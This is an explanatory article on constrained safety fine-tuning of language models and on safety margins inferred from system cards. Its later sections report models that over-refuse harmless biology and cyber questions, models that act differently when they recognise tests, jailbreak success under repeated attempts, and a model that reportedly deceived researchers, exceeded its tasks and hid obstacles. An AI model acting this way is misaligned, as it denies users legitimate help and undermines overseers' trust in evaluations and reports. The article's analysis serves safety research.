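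A language model that appears to meet the harm limit can violate it if the cost model underestimates harm. Suppose the language model's measured average cost is −0.2 and the limit is 0, an apparent margin of 0.2. If the cost model underestimates the average cost by 0.3, the true average is 0.1, which is above the limit.

Training can't reveal this mistake if it measures violations with the same cost model. A buffer would have to be at least 0.3, but the cautious model has only 0.2 of measured slack. If no other policy is truly safer, no policy meets the true limit. Scoring more responses reduces sampling error but does not reduce the 0.3 error.

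Training may even increase the cost model's underestimation of harm, because the language model learns to favour responses with a low measured cost, including harmful ones that the cost model misses. Overestimating harm does less damage. Pandit and colleagues report that it makes training too cautious or the limit impossible to meet.

The theory behind primal-dual DPO relies on human judgements instead. Several annotators say whether a response is safe, and the algorithm converts the share who call it unsafe into a cost. Under the paper's assumptions, each annotator has a 1.8% chance of calling a response with a cost of −4 unsafe. Ten annotators would all call it safe 83% of the time, and the conversion formula would then return minus infinity. Accurately estimating the cost of a very safe response therefore takes many judgements. Du and colleagues used a learned cost model in their experiments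 because collecting human feedback during training is expensive.

### Adding a minimum for helpfulness

A harm limit alone doesn't require the model to be useful. When a test prompt asked how to launder money through a business, the model trained with CS-RLHF replied that this was impossible because it is illegal. Pandit and colleagues rightly present this answer as safe, but it is also false.

A designer could add a minimum average helpfulness as a second limit. The framework of Li and colleagues allows several such minimums at once. A single policy must then satisfy every limit with slack, as with the delivery robot's two limits, so a model that refuses everything no longer qualifies.

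Suppose refusing scores −1 for harm and 0 for helpfulness, while answering scores 1 for both. If the only requirement is that average harm be at most 0, always refusing leaves a margin of 1. If average helpfulness must also be at least 0.4, the largest margin a policy can keep on both limits is about 0.067, achieved by answering about 47% of the time. If the minimum is raised to 0.5, the only permitted policy answers exactly half the time and has no margin.

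These numbers depend on the scales. Multiplying all helpfulness scores by ten would change the margin of 0.067, although a margin of zero would stay zero. The example also assumes that the model can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A model that can distinguish them could refuse only the harmful ones and keep slack under both limits. The amount of slack depends on how well it separates them, which can't be inferred from a model that refuses everything.

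### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments compare finished models and provide little evidence about margins. Du and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the Safe RLHF data. Their main versions fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and so don't run the loop the theorem covers. At λ = 3, the model scored 0.14 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness (the average cost with its sign reversed) under the first-round Safe RLHF reward and cost models. With λ between 2 and 4, the models beat most of the others, but not the third-round Safe RLHF model.

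A further version started from the λ = 2 model and updated the multiplier for 20 steps. Du and colleagues say this greatly improved performance, and they tested limits of 1.4, 1.495, 1.5 and 1.6. But at their preferred limit of 1.495, the table lists scores of −10.0 for helpfulness and −3.0 for harmlessness, far below the fixed version's scores on the same test set. These figures don't fit the paper's other results, so they are poor evidence about how a tighter limit affects reward.

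Pandit and colleagues varied the penalty and the cost model instead of the limit. Human reviewers judged the responses to prompts from the paper's own data set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe responses | Safe and helpful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

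Replacing the cost model alone helped more than replacing the objective alone, which fits the view that measuring harm is at least as hard as enforcing a limit on it. In a separate comparison of weights, every response at λ = 30 fell in the safe region, as scored by CS-RLHF's own cost model, but many became unhelpful. With a variable weight between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers, stayed unsafe.

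Human reviewers compared 1,172 pairs of responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF. With ties counted as half a win, CS-RLHF won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. The advantage is modest, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the data for CS-RLHF's cost model.

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two 3-billion-parameter models, using the BeaverTails safety data. When Safe RLHF's reward and cost models scored the Llama responses, LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the language model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF itself. When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, changing λ had little effect on the ratings. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it may have been rating general quality. The choice of evaluator can therefore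 affect whether a tighter limit appears to improve safety.

The test in LARA's implementation details is the only one here that tightens a limit until no solution remains. This table shows most of the results for Llama.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
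| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The multiplier rises slowly at first and then tenfold over the last feasible step, as the theory predicts when a margin runs out. The cap of 10 that Du and colleagues used would have been too low for the limit of −4.5. If the multipliers are accurate, tightening the limit from −4 to −4.25 lowers the KL-penalised reward by between 0.15 and 0.42 units, and tightening it further to −4.5 lowers the reward by another 0.4 to 4.3 units. The table in the paper doesn't report helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much of this loss users would notice.

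Chittepu and colleagues report how far each chosen policy stays below its limit rather than the Slater margin ρ, but their results bound ρ. One policy reaches −4.52 and none reaches −5, so ρ is between 0.52 and 1 at their chosen limit of −4, and between 0.02 and 0.5 at a limit of −4.5.

The same samples could give a direct estimate of the margin: take the lowest cost among the 20 responses to each prompt, average these minimums and subtract the result from the limit. Sampling more responses would usually find lower costs, so the failure at −5 may be due more to the number of samples than to the language model. Having people label the lowest-cost responses would show whether the policy behind the measured margin is really safe.

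## Fine-tuning language models when every response must be safe

Limits on average harm are a substitute for a stricter goal, which is to limit the harm of every response. Du and colleagues, among others, set that goal aside as too hard to enforce with a neural network. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". Some later methods still try to limit the harm of every response, while others limit how often harm occurs.

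### How an average hides harm

Under an average limit, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If one response has a cost of +50 and 99 have a cost of −1, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. The limit can be met even when most responses are unsafe. If 90 responses have a cost of +0.1 and ten have a cost of −1, the average is −0.01.

Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made it no safer, but training that counted only the positive costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

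When costs can't be negative, a limit on the average cost also limits the share of cases with high costs. If the average is at most 0.01, at most 10% of cases can exceed 0.1, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any share below this limit is possible.

Adding a buffer to a limit on the average doesn't reliably protect the worst cases. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) trained a model to rank search results, requiring the right passage to outscore the wrong ones by a set amount on average. As they tightened this limit, the average case moved further inside it, but the average shortfall among the worst 5% of test cases stayed between 112 and 145 because the model gained its extra slack on easy cases.

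### Why no finite multiplier reaches zero harm

Peng and colleagues prove that a limit on every response is equivalent to a limit of zero on the average of max(0, cost). As in the robot simulations with a limit of zero, no policy can then have slack. Their formulation also puts no upper bound on the multiplier λ.

The KL penalty makes the problem worse. By the formula that DPO uses, the best policy at a given λ scales the reference model's probability for each response in proportion to

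exp((reward − λ × cost)/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. This is positive for any finite λ, so every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 10% of the time. Harmful responses cost 1, safe ones cost 0, and both earn the same reward. The odds of harm under the best policy are then

(0.1/0.9) × exp(−λ/β).

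To bring the harm rate down to p, these odds must equal p/(1 − p), which requires

λ = β × ln[(0.1/0.9) × (1 − p)/p].

| Harm rate p | Multiplier λ at β = 1 | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 0.100 |
| one in a million | 11.6 | 0.105 |
| 0 | no finite value | 0.105 |

Each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to λ. If the reward were 1 higher for harmful responses than for safe ones, every multiplier below the first row would rise by 1.

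In this example, removing harmful responses altogether changes the model only slightly more than cutting them to 0.1%. Reaching zero harm by raising a penalty is difficult, however, because the penalty would have to be infinite. A primal-dual method also has less evidence to work from as harmful responses become rarer. At a harm rate of one in a million, a run that samples 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one.

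*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the multiplier. It shows that the strict problem has an explicit solution under mild assumptions. In the example, we get the solution by deleting the harmful responses and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.9. The solution requires the reference model to have some chance of answering each prompt safely, but it doesn't require slack. To train toward the strict goal, SafeDPO reverses any human comparison in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then applies ordinary DPO.

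A standard language model gives every response some probability, so training can only approach this solution. Reducing the probability of harmful responses to exactly zero requires an output filter that recognises every one of them.

### Limiting the share of failures

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens. Entesari and Fazlyab use one to protect a model's safety training while it learns a new task. They take prompts paired with safe responses and record how likely the starting model is to give each response. An example fails if the logarithm of that probability falls by more than 0.1, a loss of about a tenth of the probability. At most 5% of the examples may fail.

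A count of failures changes only when an example crosses the threshold, so it provides no gradient for training. The method replaces the count with a score that is zero for an example that hasn't got worse, rises steadily to 1 at the threshold, and keeps rising beyond it. The average score must stay at or below 0.05. Because every failure scores more than 1, meeting this limit keeps the true failure rate at or below 5%.

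This substitute is stricter than the original constraint because it limits the severity of failures as well as their frequency. With the main settings, the score is ten times the fall in log-probability, so the limit is an average fall of 0.005, counting improvements as zero. If log-probability fell by 1 on 1% of examples, the failure rate would be well within 5%, but the average fall would be 0.01, twice what the substitute allows.

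Each training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the change that most improves the new task, using ten task examples.
2. Estimate the average safety score and its gradient, using ten safety examples.
3. If the task change would keep the score within the limit, make it.
4. Otherwise, correct it by the smallest amount that would.

The method computes the correction's multiplier from scratch at each step, so past violations don't accumulate in it. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

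Entesari and Fazlyab state no Slater condition. They don't need to assume one with their main settings, because the starting model scores zero on every example and so has the whole allowance of 0.05 as slack. This gives them a known safe policy with a known margin, which few of the methods in earlier sections are guaranteed to have. But if the threshold is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the starting model scores 0.5 on every example, which is ten times the allowance.

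Whether the starting model met the safety threshold made little difference in practice. In a test with thresholds of 0, 0.01 and 0.05, all of which the starting model violates, the final models gave harmful responses to 31% to 32% of harmful prompts. The figure was 32% at a threshold of 0.1 and 35% at 0.2. The method steers the model back toward the threshold when it is violated, so a safe starting model helps with the guarantee but apparently isn't essential for achieving similar harm rates.

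The guarantee that the model stays within the limit assumes exact scores and gradients. With ten safety examples in a step, a single failure gives a failure rate of 10%, twice the allowance. The paper suggests a buffer against this noise but lists none among its settings. The buffer would have to be smaller than 0.05 for the starting model to still qualify.

### What the 5% limit protects

The experiments used Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful responses planted to undo the safety training. They used a classifier to judge the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. This table gives results for the smallest model on labelling film reviews and solving school maths problems. SafeGrad and AsFT are earlier defences.

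| Method | Film reviews: harmful | Film reviews: accuracy | Maths: harmful | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The method kept harm at about its starting level on both tasks. This reduced accuracy slightly on film reviews and greatly on maths, though the method still learned more maths than AsFT, the only other method in the table that kept harm low.

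However, the 5% limit covers only damage relative to the starting model, so it does not cap the overall rate of harmful answers. The Llama model gave harmful responses to 79% of the prompts before fine-tuning, up from 55% before its safety training, and the method also preserved this high rate.

The measure of damage is also imperfect. In another test, the smallest model started with a harm rate of only 20% because of a different kind of safety training called Antibody. Fine-tuning on film reviews raised the rate to 38% with the chance constraint, but to only 27% with Antibody's defence. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the probability of a fixed set of safe responses doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and suggest scoring the model's own responses instead.

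None of the other defences in the comparison limits the average of the same damage measure, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show how much of the benefit comes from limiting the share of failures.

### A separate limit for each example

Hounie and colleagues set a limit for every training example. In their safety experiment, the model's probability of giving a standard refusal must meet a minimum for each unsafe prompt and not exceed a maximum for each harmless one. Within those limits, the model should stay as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

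Each example has its own multiplier, so training can enforce the safety constraint more strongly on difficult prompts than on easy ones. Storing one number per example takes little memory. The method also adds a squared penalty for violations, because strong duality can fail for neural networks with the ordinary Lagrangian.

Some of these limits may conflict. If annotators label one prompt unsafe and a nearly identical one harmless, the model may be unable to refuse one and answer the other, and both multipliers will keep rising. The relaxed version of the method therefore lets each example exceed its limit by an amount u, at a cost of w × u², where w is a weight that the designer chooses. At the optimum, the cost of a little more relaxation equals the multiplier:

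2wu = λ, so u = λ/(2w).

With w = 10, an example that can't get closer than 0.3 to its limit then has a multiplier of 6 instead of one that grows without bound.

Hounie and colleagues prove strong duality for the relaxed problem with no Slater-type assumption, because large enough relaxations permit any model and so supply the slack. Their result for strict limits needs another condition in place of Slater's. The relaxed theorem guarantees that the method can find the best trade-off at the chosen w, but not that any particular example meets its original limit.

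The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is how often a judge model, GPT-5.1, chose the fine-tuned model's response over the starting model's on ordinary instructions, adjusted for response length.

| Type of limit | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmless responses on a second test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
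| Average, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average, tight | 100% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Every example, strict | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Every example, relaxed, w = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Every example, relaxed, w = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

A tight average limit was as safe as strict limits on every example, but its win rate was about four points lower, so the per-example limits had a modest advantage. The relaxed version is harder to rank because, at w = 20, it refused slightly more unsafe prompts than the medium average limit and had a higher win rate, but did much worse on the second safety test.

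Relaxation also affected far more than the few examples with impossible limits. Since u = λ/(2w), every example with a positive multiplier gets some relaxation, even if the model could have met its limit. A cost proportional to u would instead leave an example's limit unchanged until its multiplier reached w, then hold the multiplier there, much like the caps in earlier sections. That seems better suited to a data set with a few bad labels, but the experiments didn't include it.

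### The same model under different limits

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases only, so limiting it is stricter than limiting the overall average but looser than limiting every response. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises average reward over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. The table applies the same idea to costs. Each row is a model that gives 100 responses. Positive numbers are slack, and negative numbers show how far the model exceeds the limit.

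| Costs of the 100 responses | Average at most 0 | At most 5% above 0 | Average of the worst 5% at most 0 | Every response at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 at −1, one at +50 | 0.49 | 4 points | −9.2 | −50 |
| 96 at −0.5, four at +20 | −0.32 | 1 point | −15.9 | −20 |
| 90 at +0.1, ten at −1 | 0.01 | −85 points | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| all at −0.1 | 0.1 | 5 points | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither of the first two limits implies the other. The second model fails the average limit but meets the 5% limit, and the third does the reverse.

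The slacks in the last row are in different units, but they can be compared by how often training could make that model give a response with a cost of 50 without breaking each limit. It could do so in 5% of cases under the probability limit, 0.2% under the average limit, 0.01% under the CVaR limit, and never under the limit on every response. The 0.1 in the last column is therefore not a Slater margin, because mixing in any amount of a harmful policy breaks the limit.

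*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The trained model must be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost level. The reference policy always satisfies this constraint, so the problem has a solution. But no policy has slack at every level, because the probability of exceeding the highest possible cost is zero for every policy.

An average limit suits harms that add up and offset each other, such as mildly unhelpful answers. It needs only one multiplier, and a cautious model can satisfy it with plenty of slack.

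A probability limit is easier to interpret and to test. If 59 randomly chosen responses are all safe, a tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 5%. As with the robots, the margin equals the limit if some policy is perfectly safe, so a very low limit leaves very little margin. A probability limit also doesn't account for who is harmed. If requests for private information make up 4% of prompts, a model could answer every one and still meet a 5% limit.

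Limits on individual prompts or responses prevent safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, and they make most sense when one person's safety can't compensate for harm to another. The usual objection is that they make training brittle, since one wrong label or outlier can rule out every policy. Errors in a cost model also matter more under these limits. If the cost model scores every safe answer to a prompt as unsafe, as the test by Pandit and colleagues suggests can happen, the language model has no permitted response to that prompt. Under an average limit, the same error would only use up some slack. Strict enforcement can also make a model too cautious. Kim and colleagues say in their conference slides that SafeDPO's near-perfect safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

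The experiments by Hounie and colleagues only partly support this. Training under strict limits worked well, but the data were unusually clean. The researchers kept only examples from three categories of harm, and only if more than two annotators had judged them and all agreed. On a data set from the Safe RLHF project, separate limits changed the model's behaviour on the training examples but made almost no difference on new ones. SafeDPO refused between 36% and 75% of unsafe prompts in these experiments, a worse result than in its own paper. Even a limit on every training example covers only those examples, and most of the prompts users write will not be among them.

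## What published test results reveal about the margins of released models

AI companies test their finished models on prompts outside the training data and publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. The failure rates in these cards are test results, not limits that a training algorithm had to meet. Readers can infer a margin from them only once someone states what rate is acceptable.

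### Two failure rates

Testers measure two rates. They send requests that the model should not fulfil and count the harmful responses, and they send harmless requests and count the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports both rates and compares them with those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Harmful responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
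|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |

Each test was a single request and response. Almost all of the difference in harm came from requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these, and Opus 4.6 on less than 5%.

Both models are now several releases old. For later models, the companies summarize the changes in words. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and "among the lowest over-refusal rates" of recent models. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes the safety results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, also from September, handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Improving both rates increases the slack under any pair of limits,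 but the new model could still exceed one of them.

### How much slack a given limit leaves

Suppose a regulator capped harmful responses at 3% of harmful requests, or at 1%. These limits are illustrations, and neither comes from Anthropic.

| Limit on harmful responses | Slack of Mythos Preview | Slack of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.84 points | 2.27 points |
| 1% | −1.16 points | 0.27 points |

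Mythos Preview has slack under the first limit, but its harm is more than twice what the second permits. Its slack would also depend on whether the limit applied to all requests together or to each category. If the limit were 5%, the model would have 2.84 percentage points of slack on the overall rate but would exceed the limit for controlled substances by more than 20 points.

A released model's slack is an input margin, d, so it gives only a lower bound on the Slater margin ρ. With no limit on refusals, a model could refuse everything, and ρ would be the full 3% or 1%.

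Companies sometimes announce that a model is below a threshold without saying where the threshold is. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, didn't reach its second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, expert teams produced reports with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but says Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The model was close to the threshold if a score of 4 would have changed the decision, but had plenty of room if it would have taken an 8.

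### Limiting harm and refusals together

A model that refuses everything exceeds any useful limit on refusals of harmless requests. If that limit were 0.5%, Mythos Preview would have 0.44 percentage points of slack, while Opus 4.6 would be 0.21 points over.

A company could also mix the two models, sending each request to Opus 4.6 with probability p and to Mythos Preview otherwise. In percentage points, the mixture's rates would be

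harm = 2.16 − 1.43p, refusals = 0.06 + 0.65p.

Raising p lowers harm and raises refusals. The mixture's joint slack is the smaller of its two slacks, so the best p makes the two slacks equal, unless one model alone does better.

| Limit on harm | Limit on refusals | Best share for Opus 4.6 | Joint slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.44 points |
| 2% | 0.5% | 29% | 0.25 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 77% | −0.06 points |

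With a harm limit of 2%, neither model meets both limits alone, but a mixture of the two does. With a harm limit of 1%, no mixture meets both, even though Opus 4.6 alone meets the harm limit and Mythos Preview alone meets the refusal limit. A mixture can meet both only if the harm limit is at least about 1.2%.

These figures weight a point of harm and a point of refusals equally, which a designer might not accept. They are also only lower bounds on the joint margin, since other policies may do better than a random mixture. Most of Mythos Preview's extra harm came from requests about controlled substances, so a company could send only those requests to Opus 4.6. That would bring the harm rate close to 0.73%, and Mythos Preview would still answer harmless requests on other topics. Both limits in the last row might then be achievable, depending on how many harmless requests mention drugs and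 how reliably the system recognises the topic.

### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its Fable models. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, safeguards passed queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned these safeguards conservatively. They sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified triggers, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower.

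Outside testers reported much higher refusal rates. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators also found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and that the system flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

These results are consistent with the 5% figure because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity. But a 5% limit across all sessions would let a system refuse almost everything a biologist asked. Adding a separate limit for biologists could make the joint margin much smaller.

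Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks. This margin resembles the buffer κ rather than a Slater margin, because the safeguards block some borderline requests in case the classifiers that detect risky requests make mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that some harmless uses remain blocked, though Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

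A company can also reduce needless refusals by finding out who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. If the checks on applicants are reliable, a request that would be risky from a stranger is probably legitimate from an approved laboratory. The company can then refuse less without causing more harm, which increases the joint margin. If the checks are poor, the harm rate among approved users could rise without affecting the public model's test results.

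### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Even a perfect test score leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a model's true failure rate is p and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

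A model can meet the limit and still fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%, so slack makes a model easier to certify as well as safer.

The same applies to looser limits. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the model meets it and a 95% chance of passing a model that does.

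| True failure rate | Slack under a 1% limit | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 points | about 3,100 |
| 0.9% | 0.1 points | about 100,000 |
| 0.99% | 0.01 points | about 11 million |

When the slack is small, reducing it tenfold increases the number of trials needed about a hundredfold. The simulator scales similarly, since finding a small ρ there takes about 1/ρ² samples.

A failure rate estimated from observed failures also has an error range. If Anthropic had measured the 0.06% refusal rate on 5,000 harmless requests, it would have seen three refusals, and the 95% range would run from about 0.01% to 0.18%. That range is wide relative to the estimate, but it is entirely below the illustrative 0.5% limit.

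All these calculations assume independent trials. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in seven languages and found little difference between them. If a developer translated about 4,300 prompts into seven languages to get 30,000 trials, and the model always failed in every language or in none, the translations would add no information about its failure rate on new prompts. With no failures, the upper bound on that rate would be about seven in 10,000 instead of one in 10,000.

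### Users who search for failures

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test. Someone trying to misuse a model chooses prompts deliberately, and can reword a request, spread it over several messages or copy a method that has worked for others. If a model fails on one in 10,000 random variants of a request, a program that tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success.

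Companies therefore test models against deliberate attacks separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, the attacker would almost always succeed.

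Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. But OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model and looks for abuse afterwards, so an attacker who gets past a refusal may still not get harmful help. The 8.5% rate was measured on attack prompts, so it would greatly overstate the risk from ordinary requests.

A failure rate also depends on the combination of model and safeguards tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes independent tests of several versions of OpenAI's newest model before its release on November 17, 2026. One test consisted of requests for help with evading screening. An early version rarely refused when the outside classifiers were switched off, while versions with the full set of safeguards refused every time.

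Testing only the complete product would have missed this weakness. The product scored perfectly because its other safeguards worked, so a single way around the classifiers might have exposed a model that gave little protection of its own. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even with the classifiers off.

That second result is encouraging but harder to interpret than the first. OpenAI knew which kind of request had caused the problem when it prepared the update, and a targeted correction may not work on other requests. The 3/n rule is valid only if nobody has adjusted the model to pass the test. A new set of requests, written after the update, would give better evidence.

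### Models that recognise tests

Test results also understate a model's failure rate if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and always behaves safely on those, while the other 10% resemble real use. Only 3,000 of 30,000 trials are then informative. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is one in 1,000, ten times the bound that the rule gives for 30,000 trials. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper bound on that rate.

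Nobody knows the right percentage for current models. Anthropic warns in the limitations section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. When a model recognises a test, we lose the main reason for treating test prompts as a fair sample of real use, though that doesn't prove the model would behave worse elsewhere.

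More trials of the same kind don't solve this problem, but prompts drawn from real conversations and checks on behaviour after release should help. OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It tells readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

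### A model that missed the bar

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the internal tests. The model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

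In optimisation, a limit is binding if removing it would change the decision. OpenAI's standard appears to have been binding here, since the company had planned a launch and expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

The standard applied to a finished model, so this case doesn't show that OpenAI trained under a constraint. A company can enforce a release standard without a margin or a multiplier, because it can always withhold the model. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month, so withholding the new model only denied them an improvement. The decision would have been harder if the older model had also failed the standard.

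The size of the shortfall is unclear. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, but deception and unauthorised actions sound more serious. If the standard allowed deception in 1% of test tasks, rates of 1.2% and 10% would both fit the public descriptions. It is also unclear whether the model failed one test or several, and how much of the gap could have been measurement error. A model whose true rate was exactly at the limit would fail about half the time if a company simply compared its measured rate with the limit.

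The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI may have corrected a small fault in GPT-6.1 Astra or used a different training run. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in two tests of "blocker deception", GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped its work than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to match the old one on every alignment test before release, but outsiders can't calculate how much slack the released model has without knowing the actual thresholds.
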